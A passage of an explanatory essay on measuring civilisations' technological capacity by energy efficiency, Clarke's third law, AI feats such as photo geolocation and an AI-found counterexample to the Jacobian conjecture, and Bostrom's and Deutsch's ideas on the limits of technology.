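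In humanity's computers, a logic gate uses 0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per switch. Delivering one joule of electricity takes about 2.3 joules of fuel and other primary energy, so ε is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Dividing humanity's 1.9 × 10¹³ watts by ε gives 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations per second. On the index, K = 0.73 and B = −0.78, so Ξ = −0.05.

A negative score means only that a civilisation's capacity is below 3.8 × 10²⁸ operations per second, the rate that zero stands for. Humanity would reach the capacity its score represents only if it used its entire energy supply to switch gates. Data centres use about 0.7% of that supply.

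Gurses scores building, storing and transmitting separately from computing, each time as if the whole energy supply went to that one activity:

| Activity | Device | Joules per operation | B | Ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Logic gate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| Storing | Solid-state drive | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | −1.36 | −0.63 |
| Transmitting | Optical-fibre module | 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | −1.23 | −0.50 |
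| Building | Ribosome with designed instructions | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.46 | 0.27 |
| Building | Chip factory, per transistor | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | −1.98 | −1.25 |

Since the late 1970s people have used synthetic genes to make bacteria produce human insulin and other proteins. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, carry out the operations, and Gurses credits these to humanity because humans specified the result. Gurses takes a civilisation's overall capacity to be its best score in any class, which gives humanity 0.27, although we would have to spend all our energy on feeding cells to achieve it.

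### Why smaller is not cheaper

Gurses shows that the minimum energy needed for an operation stays the same as a civilisation learns to handle smaller things, although Barrow's scale might suggest that it falls. In Landauer's argument, the energy is needed to reduce two possible states to one, whatever the object's size. Setting a hand-sized switch, placing an atom and setting an electron's spin all have the same minimum of kT ln 2, provided that the previous state was random.

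Below the size of an atom, some operations take far more energy, because in quantum mechanics it takes energy to confine a particle to a small space. Gurses estimates that adding a proton or neutron to a nucleus takes about 10¹¹ times the reference energy, and that creating a particle confined to 10⁻¹⁸ metres takes about 10¹⁵ times the reference energy. The nucleus or particle stores this energy and a civilisation might be able to recover it, so these figures are not strict minimums. Gurses could not identify any operation at Ω-minus for which to estimate the energy.

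Making devices smaller has still saved a great deal of energy, because real devices operate far above the minimum. Since 1950 the energy per switch has fallen by 11.7 powers of ten. Gurses attributes about five of these to shrinking the transistor, which lowered the voltage and electric charge it needs. The other six or seven came with the change from vacuum tubes to early transistors. That change also involved some shrinking, and the estimate does not separate the effect of smaller size from the effect of the new type of device.

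Efficiency accounts for nearly all of the recent growth in computing capacity. Between ENIAC in 1950 and El Capitan in 2025, humanity's Ξ for computing rose by 1.35, and only 0.08 of that came from using more power. Efficiency also accounts for 82% to 92% of the gain in each of the four classes since the earliest documented energy figures, or since the Jacquard loom of 1804 for building. In copying, for example, Gurses estimates that a scribe in 793 used 29 joules per bit, Gutenberg's press used 0.22, and a solid-state drive uses a billionth of a joule.

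The older figures rely on substitute data. For the abacus in the year 1, for example, Gurses used the speed of a champion from 1946. Efficiency mattered much less for computing before electronics. An operation took about 12 joules on an abacus and still took 3.2 on ENIAC, so until 1946 humanity's computing capacity grew mainly because people used more energy.

Cutting the energy used by logic gates to Landauer's minimum at room temperature would raise Ξ by 0.57, whereas reaching Sagan's Type 1.0 with present gates would raise it by only 0.27. Once gates reach that minimum, the number of operations can grow only with more power or a colder place to release heat.

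Smaller levels do offer other advantages. Fusing hydrogen releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning the same mass of hydrogen and oxygen, so switching from burning to fusion would add 0.76 to K at a fixed rate of fuel consumption. Nuclei could also store information densely. One bit per proton or neutron would put 6 × 10²⁶ bits in a kilogram.

### What the count leaves out

Gurses's count ignores what the operations achieve. A factory that arranges atoms in a meaningless pattern scores as highly as one that builds a working machine with the same number of chosen features. Foster described the same problem with measuring freedom by counting options, and a better unit does not remove it.

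Gurses does not count moving an object between two known places, because the move can be undone, so the visitor who shifts a mountain overnight would score nothing for it. Heating and propulsion do not count either.

Ξ also leaves out reversible computing. Two civilisations could have the same Ξ even if one of them also carried out vast calculations in reversible steps, because the index would count only the results that this civilisation wrote down and the random bits that it reset. Gurses excludes reversible steps deliberately, since there is no minimum amount of energy that they must dissipate. Ξ is therefore a poor guide to how much a very advanced civilisation can think.

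The index also gives a trillion separate small calculations the same score as one long one. A Type III civilisation using close to the reference energy per operation could perform 3.5 × 10⁵⁸ operations per second, but light would take about 50,000 years to cross its radiator, so most of the operations could not depend on one another's results.

An astronomer would have trouble working out Ξ for another civilisation. They could infer its power and the temperature of its radiators from its waste heat, but not how many operations it performed with that power, so most of B would stay unknown.

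### Two civilisations that the scales rank differently

Suppose the Builders have spread through their planetary system and control 10²⁰ watts, but their computers run on crude electrical switches that use one joule per operation. The Watchmakers live on one small island and control only 10¹⁰ watts, but they can place single atoms, and their computers use 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation.

| | Builders | Watchmakers |
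|---|---|---|
| Kardashev index K | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Efficiency index B | −2.26 | −0.26 |
| Ξ for computing | −0.86 | 0.14 |
| Lifting a ten-billion-tonne mountain by 1 km | A thousandth of a second's energy | Nearly four months' energy |
| A calculation of 10³⁵ operations | 32 million years | 28 hours |

The Kardashev index puts the Builders far ahead, but Ξ and the Barrow scale both rank the Watchmakers higher. Each civilisation can do something in a reasonable time that the other cannot, so ranking by inclusion puts neither above the other.

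In Ξ, a tenfold gain in efficiency exactly offsets a tenfold loss of power. This is correct for computing, where only the ratio matters, but not for lifting a mountain, which takes the same energy however efficient the switches are.

Published scenarios contain milder disagreements of the same kind. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), the study behind Haqq-Misra's ten scenarios, includes a rapidly growing civilisation that uses no more energy than a Type I but occupies the whole solar system, as one would expect of a Type II.

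Jiang and Das try to restore a single ranking with a Civilization Development Index that combines energy, information, construction and population. Any such index needs weights, so someone has to decide how much extra energy makes up for a smaller population or fewer buildings. No physical law determines the weights, so the order of the Builders and the Watchmakers could depend on who chose them.

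### The top of the scale

As long as a civilisation radiates its heat into the present sky, B cannot exceed zero for operations that reset random bits, so Ξ cannot exceed K. B cannot reach zero either, because the radiators would have to be at the background temperature, which would require an infinitely large sphere. A Type II civilisation with radiators at room temperature would need a sphere slightly smaller than the Earth's orbit. At 3 kelvin, just above the background, the sphere's radius would be about a quarter of a light year.

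To go higher, a civilisation needs somewhere colder to put its heat. Large black holes are extremely cold, and larger ones are colder still. Gurses uses this to describe an "ultimate technology" with Ξ = 7.58, which combines two extremes.

One proposed limit is a maximum power of c⁵/4G, where c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. This comes to 9.1 × 10⁵¹ watts, or K = 4.60. It follows from a conjecture by the physicist Gary Gibbons that no force can exceed c⁴/4G. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Jowsey and Visser have proposed counterexamples.

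The other is the coldest black hole with no electric charge or spin. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, each observer has a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. The region inside the horizon is the observer's causal patch, and a black hole has to fit within it. The largest that fits, and therefore the coldest, has a mass of 4.3 × 10⁵² kilograms and a temperature of about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which gives B = 2.99.

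No civilisation could reach this combination. A black hole becomes that cold only as it approaches its maximum mass, and by then it can absorb almost no more entropy. At the conjectured maximum power, a civilisation would also use up all the energy in its patch in about 13 billion years. A charged or spinning black hole can be colder, so 7.58 is not a proven maximum.

Gurses's limit on the total number of operations is more secure, because it does not depend on the conjecture about power or on a particular kind of black hole. A causal patch can hold at most a little over 3 × 10¹²² k of entropy. Each operation that resets a random bit adds at least k ln 2, so a civilisation can perform at most about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations, however long it lasts.

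The preceding figure is generous, since converting the entire mass of the largest black hole into energy would power only about 10⁹² operations at today's reference energy per operation. This total excludes reversible steps, but Gurses gives a separate limit of 2.3 × 10¹⁰³ per second for steps of every kind in a patch.

Limits of this kind have changed before. In 1979 Freeman Dyson calculated that life in a universe that expanded for ever could process an unlimited amount of information with finite energy. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating, and Krauss and Starkman concluded that the amount of information is finite. If the acceleration does not last, Gurses's total will not be valid either.

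On present physics, though, even the top of the scale is finite. *The Search for Technosignatures* describes a Type IV civilisation, with 10⁴⁶ watts, as having "essentially omnipotent technology". At the reference energy per operation, that civilisation could perform about 4 × 10⁶⁸ operations per second. A row of 410 on-off switches has more possible settings than the 5 × 10¹²² operations available in a causal patch. The same limit on entropy applies to storage, so no civilisation could store even one bit for each setting.

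## Technology that looks like magic

Power use, efficiency and the size of the things a civilisation can handle are facts about the civilisation, whoever is looking at it. Arthur C. Clarke's best-known remark about advanced technology depends on who is looking. It is the last of his three "laws":

- If a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right. If he says that it is impossible, he is very probably wrong.
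- The only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them.
- "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

### Where the third law came from

The first law appeared as "Clarke's Law" in *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke's 1962 book about prediction. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* adds that he took "elderly" to mean over 30 in physics, mathematics and astronautics. His example was Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus but dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it. In the passage reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke explains that a nuclear equivalent of fire was missing until uranium fission provided it. The second law was an ordinary sentence in the same chapter until the French translation called it a law.

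The third law is not in the 1962 edition. The biologist Jerry Coyne could not find it in a library copy and asked his blog's readers for help in *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014). They traced it to a letter in *Science* of 19 January 1968 and to a footnote in the book's 1973 edition, where Clarke remarked that three laws had been enough for Newton. Clarke's May 1967 lecture may be an earlier source. Prucher mentions it, with a transcription from 1972, in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)* (2009), a message to a dialect society's mailing list.

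The 1968 letter was about UFOs. Clarke argued that interstellar travel would be fairly simple engineering within two or three centuries of achieving controlled nuclear fusion, and that the real mystery was why no genuine UFOs had turned up. He was thinking of technology that obeys the laws of physics but is far ahead of ours.

### Magic to whom?

If "sufficiently advanced" means advanced enough to baffle whoever is watching, the third law is true by definition. If it means a fixed level that would baffle everyone, the law is probably false, since the people who build a technology usually understand it. A more useful version is that a technology looks like magic to an observer who cannot tell, from what they know and can see, whether it works within the laws of nature or breaks them.

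On this reading, the law does not identify any particular level of power. A good card trick can look like magic, yet it takes almost no energy. Of the two imaginary civilisations compared earlier, the Builders are far more powerful than the Watchmakers, but a Victorian telegraph engineer would recognise the Builders' crude electrical switches and find the Watchmakers' atom-sized machinery much stranger.

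The same device can also seem like magic to one person and ordinary to another. An air conditioner would have astonished anyone in the eleventh century, but technicians now repair them routinely. A device can stop seeming magical once an observer learns how it works, even if the device itself hasn't changed.

Small steps can lead from ordinary technology to technology that looks like magic. Compressing air heats it, as anyone who has pumped up a bicycle tyre has felt. If the compressed air cools to the temperature of its surroundings and then expands, it becomes colder than they are. A fluid that evaporates as it expands absorbs more heat. Add a motor to drive the pump and a fan to blow air past the cold pipes, and you have an air conditioner. No single step looks like magic, but somebody who saw only the bicycle pump and the finished machine might well think the machine was magic. Technology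 therefore doesn't become magical at any particular point, and "looks like magic" cannot be a rung on the ladder of possibility.

### Seeing the plans and still not understanding

People use "magic" for at least three kinds of surprise. The audience at a card trick knows the trick is possible but not how the conjurer did it. Rutherford did not think anyone could get useful energy out of atoms. And a person might have a machine's complete design and still not see why it would work.

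The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defined the last of these, starting from a broader idea. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player is containable, because humans can play perfectly too.

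An agent can be uncontainable because it is more intelligent than we are. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. But a less capable agent can also surprise us if it searches options people rarely consider.

An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies we would not recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand why someone might bring in cold water from the river, but they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner. A companion entry, *Strong uncontainability*, adds that even the exact blueprint would not help until somebody explained how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature and how electricity can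 drive a compressor.

The definition requires a gap in knowledge, which need not involve a large difference in power. It also applies only before anyone switches the machine on, because once it is running, the owner of the house can feel that it works, whether or not they understand why.

*Strong uncontainability* also raises a more extreme possibility, that a superintelligence might have powers nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them. No one could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee, though a patient teacher could explain it to an eleventh-century scholar by teaching gases and electricity in small steps. The entry leaves open whether humans are ever in the chimpanzee's position.

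None of this requires breaking a law of nature. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the objection that it does in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*. Another page of the same supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, argues from physics that machines could think much faster than people. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand consecutive switching steps to match one neuron firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a human. What it did might look like magic to us, but would still be physically possible.

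### An AI that located photographs

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper showed a photograph of a beach to o3, then OpenAI's latest model, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. People suspected a trick, such as location data hidden in the file, so the blogger Scott Alexander ran his own test, which he described in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (GeoGuessr is a game of guessing where a picture was taken).

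Alexander gave o3 a long set of instructions that Piper had developed, followed by one picture from Google Street View and several old photographs of his own that had never been online. He took screenshots of the pictures and re-saved them to remove any hidden data, and flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with Street View.

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
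| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region; about 110 miles off when asked for a point |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Within 8 km of a point just north-east of Gorak Shep (correct) |
| Student bedroom | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of grass | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest of the US |
| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
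| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander was most struck by the rocks. He compared himself to a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans at the top of a tree because it cannot imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. He suggested that a superintelligence might have strategies as far outside our imagination as helicopters are outside a chimpanzee's. He also gave the opposing view that people can imagine far more than they can build. People have long told stories about starships, so a starship built by a much more intelligent being might impress us without being inconceivable.

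*Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collects several less dramatic explanations from Alexander's readers. One reader tested the model on ten photographs. It identified the exact resort in Costa Rica but placed central Illinois in Japan, and the reader concluded that it was good at places where tourists take a lot of pictures. That fits its successes with the Monterey beach and the Nepalese trekking route, and its failures in Michigan. Another commenter, Daniel Kang, thought OpenAI had probably trained o3 on this kind of task, since the answers are easy to check. Alexander found this plausible but noted that some models with presumably less such training did almost as well on one benchmark.

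Some human players are also remarkably good. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* describes how the GeoGuessr champion Trevor Rainbolt correctly identified a photograph of plain blue sky as taken in Indonesia, though Alexander could not tell how many failures such clips leave out. Willison (2025) reports that o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong amateur, over five rounds, but made the better guess in only two of them.

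About a year later, Goedecke ran a larger test with 200 photographs, reported in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. o3's median error was 83 kilometres with a basic instruction and 102 with Piper's long instructions. OpenAI's newer models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse, with median errors of 163 and 157 kilometres. An untrained person would struggle to match any of these figures, so the ability was real. But the long instructions that had impressed so many people did not improve it, and it did not improve as OpenAI's models became more capable in general, so how magical a feat looks is a poor guide to the power of whoever performs it.

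By the end of his test Alexander was somewhat calmer, because o3 seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky. He also wondered whether every achievement seems understandable afterwards, so that he would eventually dismiss any of them as simple pattern-matching.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

A photograph's location is hard to verify from the picture alone, but in July 2026 an AI produced an equally surprising result that mathematicians could verify at once.

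The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939, concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map takes three numbers and returns three, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, you can undo the map locally, because no two nearby points end up in the same place. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map will undo the first one completely.

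On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map for which this is false. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to check this. For the second point, xy = −3/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked proof, dated 20 July, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

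In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao concluded that brute force was very unlikely to find the map, because the map has to satisfy far more equations than it has coefficients to adjust. It consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with 120 coefficients, for a total of 360. The determinant could have degree 18, and every coefficient in it except the constant has to vanish, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip in the arithmetic).

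Mathematicians soon made the map look much less miraculous. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July and Speyer had a geometric explanation by 23 July. Tao's version starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear polynomials, so it can be split this way in three ways, and you cannot tell from the cubic alone which one someone used. But if the two factors share no root and you fix how to scale them, you can recover them after a small change to the cubic because you know roughly where each root was. So you can undo the multiplication locally but not globally. The last step is to choose a three-dimensional slice of these pairs of factors that polynomial maps can turn into ordinary three-dimensional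 space. Tao could show by calculation that such a slice exists but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

By September, van den Essen (2026) had shown in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* how to find one with very elementary mathematics and no AI. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, but this time had the advantage of knowing that a counterexample existed.

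Alpöge's map differs from the air conditioner because a mathematician in 1939 who received it in the post could have confirmed by hand that it refuted the conjecture, without learning any new facts. The AI's solution was therefore not strongly uncontainable, however hard it was to find. At first, though, the map had no explanation. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, as saying that it gave the "how" without the "why". The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed, and said in the same article that the result mostly shows that there are a lot of polynomials. The explanations found since July partly answer both of them. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

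### When experts say that something is impossible

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that two famous mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture. Correct proofs would have ruled out Alpöge's map, but both contained subtle errors. Cases like this support a popular argument about very advanced technology. Experts have often called something impossible before others did it, because the experts lacked a concept, as Rutherford lacked the concept of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Today's experts presumably lack concepts too, so we should put little trust in their claims about what a superintelligence or a million-year-old civilisation could never do. *Strong uncontainability* puts the point as a challenge: why should we be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe?

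One working method is enough to show that something is possible, but it is impossible only if every method fails, including those nobody has thought of. An expert who has merely run out of methods is therefore in a weak position to call something impossible. Rutherford was in roughly this position, because no known law ruled out the release of nuclear energy.

Other claims of impossibility rest on laws that cover every method. Conservation of energy rules out any perpetual-motion machine, so a new design does not weaken the experts' case. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but do not change nuclei, and chemists have tested these rules so thoroughly that we can expect even an arbitrarily intelligent agent to fail. The entry also treats the absence of alien visitors as weak evidence against faster-than-light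 travel, since that absence would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

New physics could overturn a law, but the replacement would have to agree with the old one wherever experimenters have already tested it. Surprises are therefore much more likely in conditions that nobody has explored than in a chemistry laboratory.

The examples in the popular argument are also selective, because people remember the experts who were wrong. Writing about pseudoscience in 1977, Isaac Asimov proposed, as a corollary to Clarke's first law, that if the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that elderly scientists have denounced, the scientists are probably right (quoted in SF Encyclopedia).

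Even a reliable law may rule out less than it seems to. Chemistry cannot turn lead into gold, but nuclear reactions can. If the imaginary visitor turned a lead pipe into gold, we should conclude that the visitor had used something other than chemistry, so the laws of chemistry would still hold. Moving a mountain overnight would break no known law either, if the visitor had enough energy and somewhere to put the waste heat.

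### Technology that looks like nature

Writers have adapted Clarke's third law many times. Shermer (2002), in *Is God nothing more than a sufficiently advanced extra-terrestrial intelligence?*, replaced technology with an alien intelligence and magic with God. To explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder suggested in 2011 that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature. We notice technology largely by its waste, such as heat, smoke and stray radio signals, and an efficient civilisation would produce less waste.

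Some technology already fits this description. Bacteria that carry a synthetic gene for human insulin look much like other bacteria, and an observer would have to read their DNA to find the engineering.

On a larger scale, physics allows only part of what Schroeder had in mind. A civilisation that enclosed its star would still give off waste heat, and even if astronomers overlooked the heat, the star would be missing from view. A civilisation that used little energy, and used it efficiently, would have much less waste heat to hide.

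Zoltán Galántai reached a similar conclusion by considering the opposite end of the scale. Astronomers recognise something as artificial by comparing it with what nature does elsewhere. If a civilisation had rearranged the whole observable universe, astronomers would have no untouched region for comparison and would mistake its engineering for the laws and contents of nature.

Clarke's observers know they have seen something they cannot explain, whereas Schroeder's and Galántai's do not suspect that there is anything to explain, so asking more experts would not help them. Observers can also mistake nature for technology, as Kardashev did when he thought the natural flickering of a quasar might be a signal.

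## Technology at the limit of what physics allows

In a 2013 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". A civilisation at this level has little of importance left to invent. Whether a civilisation meets this definition does not depend on the observer, unlike how magical its technology looks.

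Maturity has no fixed value in watts. A mature civilisation around a dim star might use less energy than an immature one around a bright star. Bostrom defines maturity as capability close to the feasible maximum, so it is less than the "ultimate technology" at the top of Gurses's scale, which no civilisation could reach. The word "close" leaves the exact threshold open.

### The completion conjecture

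Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, conjectures that unless research and development more or less stop, a civilisation will eventually acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this the technological completion conjecture. A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom defines technology broadly, to include almost any useful know-how that people can pass on, such as language and double-entry bookkeeping.

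The conjecture rests on the idea that the order of research matters little in the long run. A society might neglect some line of work for centuries, but progress elsewhere could eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort would succeed. For example, an international project took thirteen years to sequence the first human genome, but a single machine can now sequence one in about a day.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so hard to develop that even endless effort would not produce it. Or people might keep developing other technologies but never develop one that they could have, for example because of a permanent worldwide ban.

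The condition could also fail. Of the four kinds of future that Bostrom discusses (extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and "posthumanity"), extinction ends development, and a permanent plateau might too.

The conjecture depends on the words "important basic". In EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, which omits them, civilisation obtains all the capabilities that physics allows. This is false if making a music box for one particular tune counts as a capability. Tunes of a thousand notes far outnumber the 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations in Gurses's limit, so nobody could build a box for each. Bostrom's version requires only something like the general ability to build a machine that can play any tune. But "important" and "basic" are matters of judgement, so a defender could always dismiss a missing capability as neither.

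Bostrom recommends using what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science to find out what a mature civilisation could do. This means using established physics and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can build yet. He concedes that it will not always give a clear answer.

### Deutsch's two categories

The physicist David Deutsch goes further. He writes that for any transformation of physical things, in a given time and with given resources, either the laws of nature forbid it or it is "achievable, given the right knowledge". Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes this passage from Deutsch's 2011 book.

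Deutsch (2012) introduced constructor theory, a proposal for rewriting physics around this division, in *Constructor Theory*. Physicists usually start from how things are at one moment and use laws of motion to predict what will happen next. In constructor theory, the basic laws instead state which transformations can be brought about and which cannot.

Take the manufacture of ammonia. A factory passes hydrogen and nitrogen over iron, and the gases combine:

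3H₂ + N₂ → 2NH₃

The gases are the substrates, the things that change. The iron is a constructor, because it causes the change and remains able to cause it again. Strictly, the container is part of the constructor too, since in empty space the gases would drift apart before they reacted. The task consists only of the input and the output, regardless of which constructor performs it. A full description would also list the heat the reaction gives off.

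A chemist might object that iron only speeds up a reaction that could happen without it. Deutsch replies that the same is true of car factories. The parts of a car could assemble themselves through random jostling, but they would rust away long before that happened.

A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well that thing could retain its ability to do so. For example, three molecules of hydrogen and one of nitrogen can be turned into two molecules of ammonia, but not three, because three would require nine hydrogen atoms and the input has only six. A catalyst cannot add the missing atoms.

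A constructor must be able to repeat its work, so a machine with a built-in battery that will run down is not a constructor, since one day it will perform the task for the last time. Deutsch solves this by counting the charged battery as one of the inputs. Similarly, if the visitor used up an irreplaceable store of energy to move the mountain, the description of the feat should include that store.

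Some tasks are possible in only one direction. Rubbing two sticks together can turn work entirely into heat, but no process can turn that heat entirely back into work with no other effect. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) states the second law as the impossibility of certain tasks.

Deutsch also conjectures that any network of possible tasks, with the outputs of some feeding the inputs of others, is itself possible. An engineer could then show that a very advanced technology was possible by showing that each step was. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) still lists the conjecture as a proposed law, and Deutsch allows that it may be only approximately true. A network can also be possible when the tasks in it are impossible on their own. For example, conservation of energy rules out adding energy to one object, or removing it from another, with no other change, but a device can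 do both by moving energy from the second object to the first.

### Is the division a tautology?

In *Constructor Theory* (2012), a conversation for the website Edge, Deutsch admits that he finds himself "grasping for a third possibility", something that no law of physics forbids but that we could never do. He concludes that there can't be one. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) likewise has no third option besides possible and impossible.

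Deutsch argues that if some obstacle must prevent every attempt at a task from succeeding, whatever anyone learns, then that fact is itself a law of nature, and the task is forbidden. If the obstacle is only a local shortage of knowledge or resources, the task is still possible.

This makes the division very hard to refute, perhaps because it has little content. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the worry that the division amounts to saying we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it, and answers that Deutsch's real claim is that the laws of physics are the only barriers to knowledge. That claim has content, but it does not follow from the division. For example, a 256-bit password might open a file in a millionth of a second, so opening the file is achievable given the right knowledge, but anyone who has to find the password by trial and error faces about 10⁷⁷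 possibilities.

Deutsch draws a hopeful conclusion from his division, telling Edge that all evils are due to lack of knowledge. This is comforting only if someone can acquire the missing knowledge.

### Possible but out of reach

Deutsch uses "possible" to mean something close to the "physically possible" rung of the ladder, and much that is possible in this sense is not reachable.

However much a civilisation knows, it cannot make something without enough material or energy. Deutsch considers turning hydrogen into gold, which is possible only above a certain energy. Turning one gram of hydrogen into a kilogram of gold means supplying the other 999 grams as energy, which takes at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's E = mc². Humanity uses that much energy in about 80 minutes. A real machine would need far more, partly because making matter from energy also produces antimatter.

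Lack of time can also limit what technology can do. A doctor with a perfect cure cannot save a patient who is ten light years away and will die next week, because the cure cannot travel faster than light.

A civilisation's earlier choices can also rule out things it could once have done. Because cosmic expansion is accelerating, a ship that leaves today could reach some galaxies that a ship leaving in a billion years could not. A civilisation that waits that long can no longer reach those galaxies, even if it builds much better ships in the meantime.

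A rival can stop a civilisation from doing something that physics allows. If two civilisations each want to enclose the same star for their own use, either could do it if the other stayed away, but they cannot both succeed, even if both improve their technology.

Deutsch recognises part of this gap. He calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes finding the raw materials and building the constructor as well as using it. The name refers to the pharaoh in the Bible who made his slaves gather their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Deutsch hopes that the laws of constructor theory will eventually explain those conditions by narrowing down how the universe could have begun, but nobody has shown that they do.

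### A person burned and scattered

Could a mature civilisation bring back someone who died fifty years ago, if the body was burned and the wind scattered the ashes?

Making a human body out of carbon dioxide, water and minerals breaks no law of nature, since plants and animals together already do it. The hard part is knowing which body to make, and especially which brain.

In one sense the information still exists. Deutsch notes that under all known laws of motion, the final state of an isolated system determines its initial state. Someone who knew the exact present state of everything the fire had affected could in principle calculate the earlier state of the living brain. But part of the fire's heat left the Earth as infrared light, which is now almost fifty light years away, and nothing that sets out today can catch up with it. The smoke has mixed with the whole atmosphere, and quantum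 mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure what remains.

Guessing the right brain would not work either. Even 410 on-off switches have more possible settings than the total number of irreversible operations any civilisation could perform, and describing a brain would surely take far more than 410 bits. A civilisation that guessed correctly by luck would have no way to know it had.

Letters, films and the DNA of relatives would narrow the search, and might be enough to make somebody who resembled the dead person. A complete genome would give only an identical twin without the memories. The civilisation cannot make a perfect copy in this case, and philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect copy would be the same person.

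Deutsch could put this case in either category, depending on how the task is described. Turning certain raw materials into a body with a specified structure is possible, and the only obstacle is that nobody knows the structure. But the laws of physics probably forbid working out the structure from the evidence still within reach, because that evidence does not contain enough information. His division is consistent with both descriptions, but under the first, a task can be "achievable, given the right knowledge" even if nobody can ever obtain that knowledge.

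The completion conjecture is also consistent with this case, because it concerns general capabilities. A mature civilisation might be able to rebuild anyone from a sufficiently detailed record but have no record of this person.

If the visitor did bring the person back, with memories that old friends could confirm, the most likely explanation within known physics would be that the visitor had recorded the person's brain before the fire. That would be an extremely difficult measurement, but it would not require power over the past.

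### Kaku's three classes

The physicist Michio Kaku sorted imagined technologies by a different method in his 2008 book *Physics of the Impossible*:

| Class | Relation to known physics | When it might arrive | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Impossible today, but breaks no known law | This century or the next, perhaps in modified form | Force fields, teleportation, starships |
| II | At the edge of what we understand | Thousands to millions of years, if ever | Time machines, travel faster than light |
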